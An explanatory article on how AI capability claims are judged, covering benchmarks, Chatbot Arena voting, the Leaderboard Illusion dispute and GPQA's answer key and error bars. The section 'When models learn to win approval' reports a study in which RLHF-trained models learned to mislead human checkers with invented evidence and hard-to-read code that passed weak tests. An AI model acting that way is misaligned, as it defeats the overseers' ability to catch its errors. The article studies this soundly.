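# Who Can Judge Expert-Level AI Performance, and How Far Claims About It Can Be Trusted

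## The problem: improvements that most people cannot check

A capability claim is a statement that an AI model can do a certain kind of task at a certain level. The model's developer usually makes it, often on the day of release. *Sam Altman Defends GPT-5*, in The Hans India, reports that after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the company's head of research ranked the model with top competitors in mathematical olympiads. In November 2026, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains".

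Hardly anyone who reads such a sentence can check it. Huyen points out in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* that most people can tell when a first grader's sum is wrong, but few can do the same for a doctoral-level solution. Everyone else has to trust a grader, meaning the person, program, model or committee that decides whether an answer is right or which of two is better.

### Solving, checking and recognising

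Solving a problem means producing a correct answer from the question alone. Checking means deciding whether a given answer is correct. Recognising means picking the better of two answers, which a person can do even when both are wrong.

Suppose two models, A and B, each write a letter to a landlord about a tenant's broken boiler. Both letters are fine, and the tenant has no reason to prefer either model. Now both models attempt a graduate-level problem, to prove that a certain sequence of integrals converges to a given value, and each writes two pages. B swaps a limit and an integral without checking the conditions that permit the swap. This step can fail, for example with a spike of height n and width 1/n at the left end of an interval. The area under the spike is always 1, but as n grows, the value at any fixed point inside the interval eventually drops to 0. The areas therefore tend to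 1, while the limiting function has area 0. A student of analysis would probably catch the gap, but the tenant sees two proofs that look equally good and, if pressed to choose, goes by length or tone.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) describes a similar case in law, in which models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The examining committee praised the models' style and language but gave every one of them zero for the legal provisions they used. Some of the statutes they cited did not exist. A reader without legal training could have judged only the style and language.

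*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) distinguishes solving a question from checking an answer. A solver sees a question and must produce a correct answer. A checker sees a question and a response and must decide whether the response is correct. A multiple-choice test supplies the question, one correct answer and several wrong ones, and asks the model only to tell them apart. This can be much easier, and sometimes it does not even require the question. When the researchers trained a small model on the answer options alone, it picked the right option 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with ten options per question, where guessing gives 10%.

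Checking is also usually easier than solving, because a solver has to search through many possible answers and a checker looks at only one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) connects this to the P versus NP question in computer science, which asks whether such a search can in general be avoided. *Hard2Verify* (2025) offers some evidence from difficult mathematics, where three models judged the steps of their own solutions correctly more often than they had produced correct steps. But that is a low bar, because a model that approved every step without checking would agree with the human markers whenever a step was correct, and so would match its solving rate. There are also exceptions, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites earlier work in which models were better at producing things than at verifying them.

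How far a check can be trusted depends on the field. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three requirements for a checker: its verdicts should track the truth, checking an answer should take far less work than producing one, and a model trained against the checker should not be able to get false claims approved. By that standard, reliable checkers exist only for formal matters such as proofs, running programs and the rules of games. Elsewhere, imperfect checking limits improvement. In a simulation, a grader whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality chose the candidate it scored highest out of 4,096, and achieved only half the improvement that a perfect grader would have.

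### Lovely's argument that progress had become invisible

*Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (Lovely, 2025), published in Time magazine on 8 January 2025, is the best-known account of how this problem affects public opinion. Its author, the journalist Garrison Lovely, contrasted newspaper reports of a slowdown and ordinary users' experience of chatbots that still made up facts and miscounted the letters in "strawberry" with OpenAI's recent announcement of o3. That model spent longer reasoning before it answered and achieved record scores on technical tests. Lovely concluded that progress had moved into work most people never do, and feared that the public and policymakers would ignore it because they could not see it first-hand.

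The benchmark results he cited are now dated. One was on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which a model had outscored human specialists. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, now lists GPQA's Diamond subset among its legacy evaluations on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. He also cited a rise from 4.4% to about 72% in a year on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real faults in open-source software. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, relay OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks models often fail on that benchmark have tests that reject working code, which lowers scores, and that scores increasingly reflect what models saw in training, which raises them.

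Lovely's third piece of evidence was a contest that METR, an independent evaluation group, ran between AI agents and human engineers on machine-learning tasks. The agents won when both sides had two hours, and the median engineer won over longer periods, though at eight hours the best agents still beat more than a third of the humans. METR said it had put limited effort into setting up the agents and expected them to do better with a better set-up. The results cover only agents from 2024 and probably understate what even those agents could do.

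Lovely's essay about readers who cannot check AI's improvements relied on a result that he was in no position to check himself. As first published, it cited a "groundbreaking" MIT paper, which reported that materials scientists discovered 44% more materials with AI assistance. In May 2025, MIT announced that, after a confidential review, it was seeking the paper's withdrawal from public discourse. Lovely added a notice to his companion post, *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, and Time later cut the reference from the essay.

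The argument has lasted better than the numbers. When many users found GPT-5 disappointing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered much the same explanation: "Most people are not physics researchers." He may well have been right, but a developer whose model had not improved at physics could say the same, and The Hans India noted that OpenAI had not disclosed specific examples. Futurism quoted a rival interpretation from the AI critic Gary Marcus, who said he did not hear many companies say that 2025 models were much more useful to them than 2024 models, whatever the benchmarks showed.

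Both readings can be true of the same model. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, published in the newsletter thezvi in late November 2026, collected first reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra. One user said that it had finished a mathematics project after two months of work with a competing model. The media company Every tried it on daily writing, design and coding, and reported that nobody on its team of thirty loved it. These are anecdotes, mostly from social media, and some of the people who praised the mathematics could not check it.

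### How a score comes about

Most capability claims rest on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a rule for marking them. The marks often come from comparing a model's answers with an answer key, a list of reference answers. If a question asks for the greatest common divisor of 15 and 20, the key should list 5. If it lists another number, a model that answers correctly loses marks.

The question may also have been in the model's training data. The presence of test questions or their answers in that data is called contamination. If the data had included a web page with that question and its answer, "5", the model could have repeated the answer without doing any arithmetic. To guard against this, testers use a held-out set, a group of questions that they keep from the public and from the developers whose models they test. Artificial Analysis marks five of the nine tests in its current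 index as private.

Keeping a test secret does not prevent saturation, which happens when the best models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them. On MMLU, an older knowledge test, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 scored 86%. Lovely observed in *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, a piece in his newsletter Obsolete, that no successor could repeat that jump because only 14 points were left.

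Akhtar and colleagues measure a benchmark's saturation with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth best scores divided by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the top models become indistinguishable. On a test of 400 questions where the best model scores 95% and the fifth best scores 93%, it is about 0.93. If the fifth model scored 70% instead, the index would be below 0.01. Of the 60 benchmarks they studied, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which counts as high or very high saturation.

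That count depends heavily on how the index treats test size. To keep very large tests from dominating, the researchers treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n, so 400 questions count as 20. With all 400 counted, the index in the first example drops from 0.93 to about 0.24. In the researchers' own sensitivity check, counting every question barely changed the ranking of benchmarks, but fewer than a fifth stayed in the same band. They also found that private tests saturate much as public ones do, but their sample had only four private tests, so they were unlikely to detect a modest difference.

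Scores also depend on the harness, the software around a model during a test, which sets its tools, memory, time and number of attempts. Scores from different set-ups therefore should not be plotted on one line of a chart. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a series of puzzle tests, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 70.3% with another. A different harness is probably also why Lovely gave o3 about 72% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2025 and the newer GPT-5 only 65% in August.

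For free-text answers, many testers use an LLM judge, a language model that marks other models' answers. These judges are much more reliable when they have the answer key. Chandak and colleagues compared several marking methods against a rule-based check on school competition mathematics, using a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The model DeepSeek v3 scored 0.98 when it only had to match answers to the reference, and 0.72 when it had to judge correctness without it. Multiple choice scored 0.26, mostly because of false positives, wrong answers that the grader accepts as right. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses this advantage by giving its judges the reference material, so they need not be as strong as the models they mark. Judges without a key can also be biased. Huyen cites experiments in which GPT-4 favoured its own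 answers, and in which two models preferred longer responses with factual errors to shorter correct ones.

A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets and how they are counted. Say a model tries one question four times and answers correctly once. Its mean@4, the average share of correct attempts, is 25%, and its pass@4, the share of questions solved at least once, is 100%. Both figures are accurate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so given 64 attempts at each question, a model will solve about 96% of the questions it gets right one time in twenty.

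A high pass@k is very useful to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded, such as a programmer with a good set of tests. Someone who cannot check gets one answer and should look at mean@k. Willison's software blog gives the example of a food delivery app that works 80% of the time. Its pass@4, the chance that at least one of four independent orders succeeds, would be 99.8%, but a fifth of orders would still fail.

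### Who relies on the claims

An inflated claim and an understated one do different damage, and the damage depends on who believed it.

Users who overrate a model may act on its mistakes, like the lawyers Huyen mentions who submitted evidence that an AI had invented. Users who underrate it go without help it could have given them, or keep judging AI by a model they tried two years ago.

The differences in ability that buyers pay for can be tiny. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (November 2026) reported that Google's model led the Artificial Analysis index with 59 points to 58 for its nearest rival, a gap that may be within the noise of the test. The larger risk is paying for ability that the work doesn't need. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already cannot justify the price of one of the most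 expensive models. Buyers can also make the opposite mistake and reject a model that could have done the job, because it scored badly when tested with a poor harness.

Regulators and legislators have to decide whether a danger is real before they can examine it closely. They may write rules against harms that no model can cause if they trust claims of ability too much, or have no rules in place for real harms if they trust them too little. Two days after GPT-5 came out, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Obsolete presents this as an effect on policy of misreading the launch. The timing is consistent with that, but Sacks may already have held the view.

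Developers rely on capability claims in their own safety rules, which require stricter precautions for more capable models. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone may download, OpenAI tested whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI concluded that the model might add marginally to what other open models already offered. If the test had understated the model's ability, OpenAI could not have taken the weights back. An overstated result would have kept a useful model from the public without improving safety.

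In most of these cases the person who relies on the claim is not the one who checks it. That job falls to graders of very different kinds:

- Ordinary users vote for the better of two anonymous answers on the website Chatbot Arena.
- Specialists write the answer key in advance for tests such as GPQA, whose questions non-experts cannot mark.
- Automatic judges mark answers to physics problems, and physicists sometimes mark the same answers again.
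- The keepers of a private test, such as FrontierMath in mathematics, mark models on questions they do not publish.
- Programming contests run each submitted program on test cases and accept it if the outputs are right.
- Officials of the International Mathematical Olympiad read written proofs and award points.
- Lean, a proof assistant, checks mechanically whether each step of a proof follows, once someone has supplied a formalisation, a translation of the proof into Lean's language.
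- Appointed committees read claimed proofs of famous problems and decide whether they hold.
- Expert panels compare or criticise work for which no answer key exists.
- Outside evaluators, bodies other than the developer, test a model themselves, sometimes with access that the public lacks.

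## Chatbot Arena: votes by ordinary users

Chatbot Arena is a public website where anyone can compare AI models for free. LMSYS, a research organisation that began at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it in April 2023. The site was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. Developers often cite their place in its ranking.

A visitor types any question or request, and the site picks two models, which answer side by side under the labels A and B. The visitor can carry on the conversation and then votes for the better model, declares a tie or rejects both answers as bad. The site names the models only after the vote, so voters can't favour a model for its reputation. There is no answer key, and nobody involved has to know the right answer. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked for comparisons because they could not hold so many different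 people to one marking scheme. By January 2024, some 90,000 users had cast about 240,000 votes.

### From votes to ratings

The site turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a single number for strength. On the Elo scale familiar from chess, the formula is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings and P is the share of votes A should win, leaving ties aside. If A's rating is 100 points higher, the exponent is −0.25. Since 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, A should win 1/1.56 of the votes, or about 64%. A lead of 5 points predicts 50.7%, and a lead of 400 predicts 91%. The programming site Codeforces rates its contestants on a similar scale.

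A computer calculates the ratings that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. Suppose A wins 64% of its votes against B, and B wins 64% against C. The best fit puts A 100 points above B and B 100 points above C, and predicts that A would win 76% against C, even if no one has compared the two. This lets the site rank hundreds of models without pairing each with every other. But it assumes that a single number can capture how strong each model is. If C is unusually good at poems, and the people who compared it with A mostly wanted poems, A might win only 55%. No set of ratings then fits all three results exactly, so the best fit only approximates them.

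Only differences between ratings matter. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would leave the predictions unchanged, so a rating of 1,500 does not correspond to any particular level of ability. If one model is rated above another, that means only that voters tended to prefer it.

### What the votes reward

Chiang and colleagues compared the crowd with better-informed judges. They asked graduate students at Berkeley to judge 160 past battles between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models. The students judged the answers blind and checked the facts with a search engine, spending three to five minutes on each battle. Voters agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The researchers attributed most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

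Those figures are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the battles no matter who judged. Against Llama-2-13b, the voters preferred it 81.2% of the time and one of the experts 89.4%. Two people who picked it at those rates without reading anything would agree on about 75% of the battles (0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106). The voters and that expert agreed on 73%. In the other three comparisons between voters and an expert, agreement was 5 to 12 points above chance. These estimates are rough because they ignore ties. The votes still clearly identified the stronger model, but the test gives little reason to trust any single vote. Both experts also preferred GPT-4-Turbo more often than the voters did, which suggests that the votes understated its lead.

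Voters respond to presentation as well as content. In 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, reached the top three. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined the model's battles against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and attributed the result to GPT-4o-mini's lists and line breaks, and to Claude's tendency to refuse requests. Wu and Aji tested the same weakness in *Style Over Substance*, using deliberately flawed answers. Raters preferred answers with factual errors to those that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

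To correct for style, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added terms to the rating formula for differences between the two answers in length and in formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text. Fitting the formula estimates how much votes depend on these differences when the models' strength is held constant, and removes that effect from the ratings. The correction changed the ranking. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended it to emojis and emotional tone.

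The correction can also remove credit that a model deserves. An answer may be longer because it includes a step that the other left out, and Arena warns that a positive tone may go together with better answers. The correction can't help a voter choose between the two convergence proofs from the previous section, which could have the same length and layout.

Surge AI, which sells human labelling and so has a commercial interest in the question, examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It concluded that voters favour answers that look competent over answers that are right. This assessment is much harsher than the Arena's own check, but it is hard to evaluate without knowing how Surge AI chose the votes and treated ties.

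### Llama 4 and the private tests

In April 2025, Meta released a model named Llama 4 Maverick, but a different version, labelled "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", competed on the Arena. The Arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised "to optimize for human preference", and that they were changing the site's rules (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said on a podcast that the released version had no such tuning and ranked lower (also quoted in Willison, 2025). According to Surge AI, the customised model would respond to "what time is it?" with bullet points, bold text and emojis but not give the time.

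Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published a much broader criticism, *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They analysed two million battles and found that a few large developers had privately tested many unreleased variants on the Arena. Meta had tested 27 in a single month before releasing Llama 4. Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they chose not to release.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates a rating even if the variants are equally good. If all 27 variants have the same true strength and chance moves each measured rating by about 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation in which the gain could exceed 100 points. Arena replied that they had chosen the amount of random variation arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests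 and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes came in. A model with an 11-point lead is expected to win 51.6% of votes.

Arena is right that luck matters less as votes accumulate. But some differences between variants last, and a developer that tries 27 of them can keep the one voters like most. Arena saw this as a benefit, arguing that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. It is a benefit only if the variant voters like most is also better at something else, and Maverick is a reason to doubt that.

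The two sides also argued over data. Each battle gives a developer a fresh prompt and a verdict, both useful for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, shared 29.7%. Arena accused them of counting open models at only 8.8%, and said the true figure was 40.9%. Most of this disagreement comes from different definitions of "open". The paper's figure of about 9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding the open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, close to Arena's number.

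To measure how much Arena data helps, the researchers trained a model on increasing amounts of it. As the data's share of the training mix rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an LLM judge instead of human voters. The experiment shows that training on Arena prompts makes a model much better at Arena prompts, at least as scored by an LLM, but it doesn't show how many rating points a developer could gain on the live site.

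Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, as the paper discloses. Sacra's investor research piece *Arena as Nielsen for LLMs* reports that AI developers pay the Arena for evaluation campaigns, while its voters work for free.

Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every private score and to cap the number of variants, perhaps at three per developer. Arena answered that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It promised to say more clearly which models it had retired. It also promised that if more than ten models had been in private testing at once, it would mark a new score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. It did not agree to publish the scores of models that developers never released.

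### Expert prompts and the people who vote on them

The Arena now has a separate ranking for expert questions. According to LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, a language model tags a prompt as expert if it seems to show a specialist's reasoning or knowledge. About 5.5% of prompts get this tag. Another model sorts prompts into 23 fields of work. Eight of these fields, including medicine and healthcare, law and government, and mathematics, have their own rankings.

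These labels describe the question, so they don't show whether the voter is an expert. According to Arena's help page, "expert contributors" wrote the expert prompts, but a tag based on a prompt's text can't establish that. One of the site's examples asks for an explanation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and its use in proving that Nash equilibria exist. A mathematician could have written that prompt, but so could a student studying for an exam, who would then vote on two explanations without knowing whether either was right.

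The ranking on expert prompts separates models that score about the same on general ones. In December 2025, LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 1,460 and xAI's Grok 4.1 at 1,465 on general prompts. On expert prompts, Opus scored 1,545 and Grok 1,440. By the rating formula, Opus would win just under half the votes on general prompts and about 65% on expert ones. LMArena attributes such gaps to experts' higher standards. They might also arise because harder prompts produce failures that anyone can see, such as code that doesn't run.

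Voters with a strong shared taste would also produce a wider gap between models, so the gap does not prove better judgement. LMArena compared its expert ranking with GDPval, an OpenAI test of professional tasks that relies on human specialists. The five models on both lists come in the same order, except that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are swapped. This is encouraging, but five models is a small sample.

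A competing platform, Scale Showdown, takes its voters' professions from their résumés. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, report that in more than 100,000 comparisons there, a person's profession influenced which models they preferred, beyond the effect of the topic. But a voter whose résumé says they are a lawyer may not have checked the citations before voting.

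### When models learn to win approval

Human preferences also shape the models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people sometimes approve wrong answers, the chatbot may learn to write the kind of wrong answer they approve.

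*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens under ordinary training, when nobody asks the model to deceive. The study compared each of two small open models before and after RLHF.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 checkers, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and did not tell the checkers which version of the model had produced an answer.

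They trained one version of the reading model on votes from Chatbot Arena and another on judgements of similar arguments. For programming they had too few human ratings, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, which resembled the simple checks that people had written in a pilot study. The false-positive rates below cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

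| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' actual correctness. The reading model invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the checkers' own tests. Checkers worked at least as hard as before, using the full three minutes on reading questions and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models gave more right answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

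The time limit matters a great deal in the reading task. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which take around 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Checkers had three minutes, so they had to rely on the model's argument. People with no time limit could do better, and the task's answer key came from such readers. But Arena voters have no passage to consult, and Wen and colleagues point out that people who give this kind of feedback often spend about a minute on it.

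The experiment showed that training for approval can make errors harder to catch. But its models had about seven billion parameters and were far weaker than today's, and the programming reward only imitated human judgement. Its percentages may not apply to a 2026 model, and finding out would require repeating the experiment on one.

### The argument from usefulness

Defenders of voting can reply that users are the right judges, because chatbots exist to be useful to them. Chiang and colleagues call human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric" in their slides. On this view, if people can't tell a new model from the old one on their own questions, the improvement matters little to them, however well the new model scores in physics.

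For many purposes this is correct. The tenant with the broken boiler knows better than any specialist which letter sounds like something he would send, and a model's skill with integrals doesn't help him. The same is true for people who want a recipe, a birthday speech or a small program they can test by running it.

But people can also fail to notice improvements that they would prefer in a blind comparison. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that had not changed in that time. Voters became harder to please. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average level of 17.1%. But their view of which model was better did not change, since the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat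 in 2024, when most of the votes came in.

Voters' standards rose about as fast as the models improved. According to the site's ratings, a typical model from August 2024 would have beaten one from May 2023 about 78% of the time, yet "both are bad" votes made up 19.4% of the total at the start and 20.6% at the end. Chen and colleagues found that individual voters' standards also rose over time, although they could identify voters only by network address, which several people may share. They also had only labels for the prompts' language, topic and difficulty, not the text, so the questions may have become harder in ways the labels didn't capture. Still, a user's feeling that a new model is no better than the last is weak evidence that the model hasn't improved.

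The argument from usefulness fails when voters can't yet know whether an answer is useful. Arena visitors vote straight after reading. If the tenant's letter cites a housing law that doesn't exist, he may be happy with it until the landlord's solicitor replies. Wen's readers earned $3 for each correct judgement and $1.50 for each wrong one. After the model had trained on Arena votes, they approved its answers more often and were wrong more often, so the more persuasive answers reduced their earnings.

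Arena votes also leave out a model's value to anyone except the user who votes. A patient who never asks a chatbot about chemistry would not notice that one model is better at it than another. If the better model helps a laboratory find a drug that she later takes, the improvement benefits her greatly, but her vote could not have reflected it.

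## GPQA: science questions that non-experts cannot mark

Arena voters can't settle whether a chemistry answer is right. GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) instead uses an answer key from specialists, so a simple program can mark the answers. David Rein and colleagues published it in 2023 as a set of 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. "Google-proof" means a capable person with a web browser will still usually get the answer wrong.

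### How experts wrote and tested the questions

Specialists wrote the questions. Other specialists in the same field then tried to answer them, and so did skilled people from outside the field, who could search the web freely. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research organisation Epoch AI, says the experts tried each other's questions, which showed that the chemistry questions were hard even for physicists.

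*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field chose the answer in the key 65% of the time on GPQA. People outside the field did so 34% of the time, although they averaged more than half an hour per question.

Guessing gives 25%, so these figures overstate what both groups knew. If people who don't know an answer pick at random, a score of s means they knew (s − 0.25)/0.75 of the answers. By that estimate, the outsiders knew about 12% and the experts about 53%. The true shares are probably lower, because people can often rule out an option or two.

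The experts also disagreed with the answer key on about a third of the questions. Adjusting for mistakes found afterwards raises their score to 74%, which leaves about a quarter of the answers in dispute.

Most published scores now come from GPQA Diamond, a stricter subset of 198 questions. Both expert testers answered each of these questions correctly, and according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, no more than one of three non-experts did. If two specialists independently reach the question writer's answer, that answer is more likely to be right, though all three could share a misconception.

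This selection makes it harder to compare models with people. The experts' 65% comes from the full set of questions, and they would do better on Diamond because it keeps questions that they got right. A model that scores 70% on Diamond has not necessarily beaten them. A fair comparison needs specialists who had no part in choosing the questions.

### Why the questions had to defeat non-experts

According to MindStudio, Rein was motivated by the problem of scalable oversight, which is how people can supervise AI systems in subjects where they lack the expertise to judge the answers. To study this, researchers need questions that the supervisor can't answer but someone else can.

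GPQA supplies both questions that non-experts struggle to answer and a key to check their answers against. Researchers can give a physicist a chemistry question, let a model argue for one of the options, and record which option the physicist accepts. They can then use the key to tell whether the help was useful, raising accuracy from 34% towards the experts' 65%, or only made the physicist more confident. The reading experiment by Wen and colleagues had a similar design, but more time might have helped its checkers, whereas half an hour with a search engine did little to help GPQA's non-experts.

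The same property makes GPQA useful as a test of models. A reader who can't follow the chemistry has to trust only the answer key, which specialists wrote once, before anyone had a new model to promote. But the key can't help that reader decide whether a chatbot has correctly answered a chemistry question that isn't in GPQA.

The marking program checks only the letter a model chooses, so a model gets full marks for the right letter even if it got there by a faulty argument or by luck. A correct answer in the wrong format is marked wrong, which is how, according to Epoch AI, some models score below the 25% that guessing would give. In Epoch's runs, one version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, scored 13%.

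### From near chance to saturation

Epoch AI ran many models on Diamond itself, which makes their scores easier to compare than developers' own figures.

| Model | Version released | Score on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | November 2023 | 28% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 42% |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 54% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 76–77% |
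| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 84% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 87% |

The largest jump came with o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Small differences between scores from different sources mean little. For the original GPT-4, *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* gives 39%, but Epoch AI measured 31% for the June 2023 version.

Scores then levelled off. In runs by Vals AI, a company that tests models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from February 2026 scored 95.45% and was still first on 1 September. The runner-up was 0.25 points behind, or half a question on a test of this size. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores have saturated.

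Also in September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 96.0% for the company's new model and between 92.6% and 95.3% for five other models. Each figure is the model's best score across effort settings, so luck raises it slightly, as it did the score of the best of many private variants on the Arena.

The two tables rank the models differently. OpenAI reports 95.3% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 94.6% for its own GPT-5.6 Sol, while Vals AI reports 94.4% for Gemini and 95.2% for Sol. Differences of this size are within the test's margin of error, so the rankings could differ without anyone having cheated.

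### The margin of error

The usual formula treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar questions that the experts might have written. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score s on n questions, each marked right or wrong, as

SE = √(s(1 − s)/n)

and the 95% interval as s ± 1.96 × SE. For a score of 96% on 198 questions, the standard error is √(0.96 × 0.04/198), or about 1.4 points. The interval is therefore about ±2.7 points, from 93.3% to 98.7%. For a score of 94% it runs from 90.7% to 97.3%.

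When two models take separate tests of this size, the standard error of the difference between their scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For scores of 96% and 94%, this is 2.2 points, so the lead is 2 points ± 4.3, and the lower-scoring model could easily be the better one. The test would need more than 900 questions for the margin of error to be smaller than a 2-point lead.

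In 2024, Diamond scores still distinguished models clearly. In Epoch AI's runs, GPT-4o scored 49% and o1 scored 77%, a gap of 28 points with a margin of about ±9. Margins are wider in the middle of the scale than near the top, but the gaps between models there were much larger.

The formula also fails for a perfect score. It gives a margin of error of zero, but a model that gets 1.5% of such questions wrong on average would still answer all 198 correctly about one time in twenty.

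Models usually answer the same questions, and a comparison can use that fact. Miller recommends taking the difference between the two models' marks on each question and calculating the standard error from those differences:

SE = √(Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)))

Here dᵢ is 1 if only the first model got question i right, −1 if only the second did, and 0 if both were right or both were wrong. d̄ is the average of these differences. Questions that are easy for both models, or hard for both, no longer add noise.

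Suppose model A gets 8 questions wrong and model B gets 12 wrong, so that A leads by roughly 96% to 94%. If four of the errors are on the same questions, the margin of error on the lead shrinks from ±4.3 points to ±3.4, which is still larger than the two-point lead. If B gets all eight of A's questions wrong and four more, the margin is just under ±2.0 and the lead is barely larger than the margin. But that result would depend on four questions, and if two equally good models differed on four questions, all four would favour the same model one time in eight.

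Asking each question several times and averaging the marks also helps, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Miller gives an example in which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance of the model's score by a third, and four cut it by half. More repeats could never cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that combining repeats with question-by-question comparison can reveal differences between models several times smaller than those the usual method detects.

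Miller observed in 2024 that most question-and-answer tests came without error bars. Published error bars may also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical testing software are 40% to 60% too small.

### Wrong entries in the key

If eight of the 198 answers in Diamond's key were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only 190/198, or 96%. A model that made eight mistakes would get the same score if the key were perfect. Audits of other science tests, described in the next section, have found wrong answers in their keys.

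A few wrong entries in the answer key can also hide how much a model has improved. Models A and B, with 8 and 12 answers marked wrong, have published scores of 96% and 94% whether or not the key is correct. If the key is perfect, A makes two thirds as many mistakes as B. If six entries are wrong and both models answered those questions correctly, A has made two real mistakes and B six, so A makes only a third as many.

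A model can score above (198 − w)/198 only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the key. It might have learned the same misconception as the question writer, or its training data might have included the key. GPQA is public, so contamination is a real possibility, and a very high score may be a reason for suspicion.

### What a high score supports

Burnham thinks that if a model scores high on GPQA without having trained on it, the model should be able to answer other self-contained, graduate-level science questions, including ones that take a specialist to solve. This is a narrower claim than the common description of GPQA as a test of "PhD-level science" suggests. GPQA was not designed to measure how much this ability would help a working scientist.

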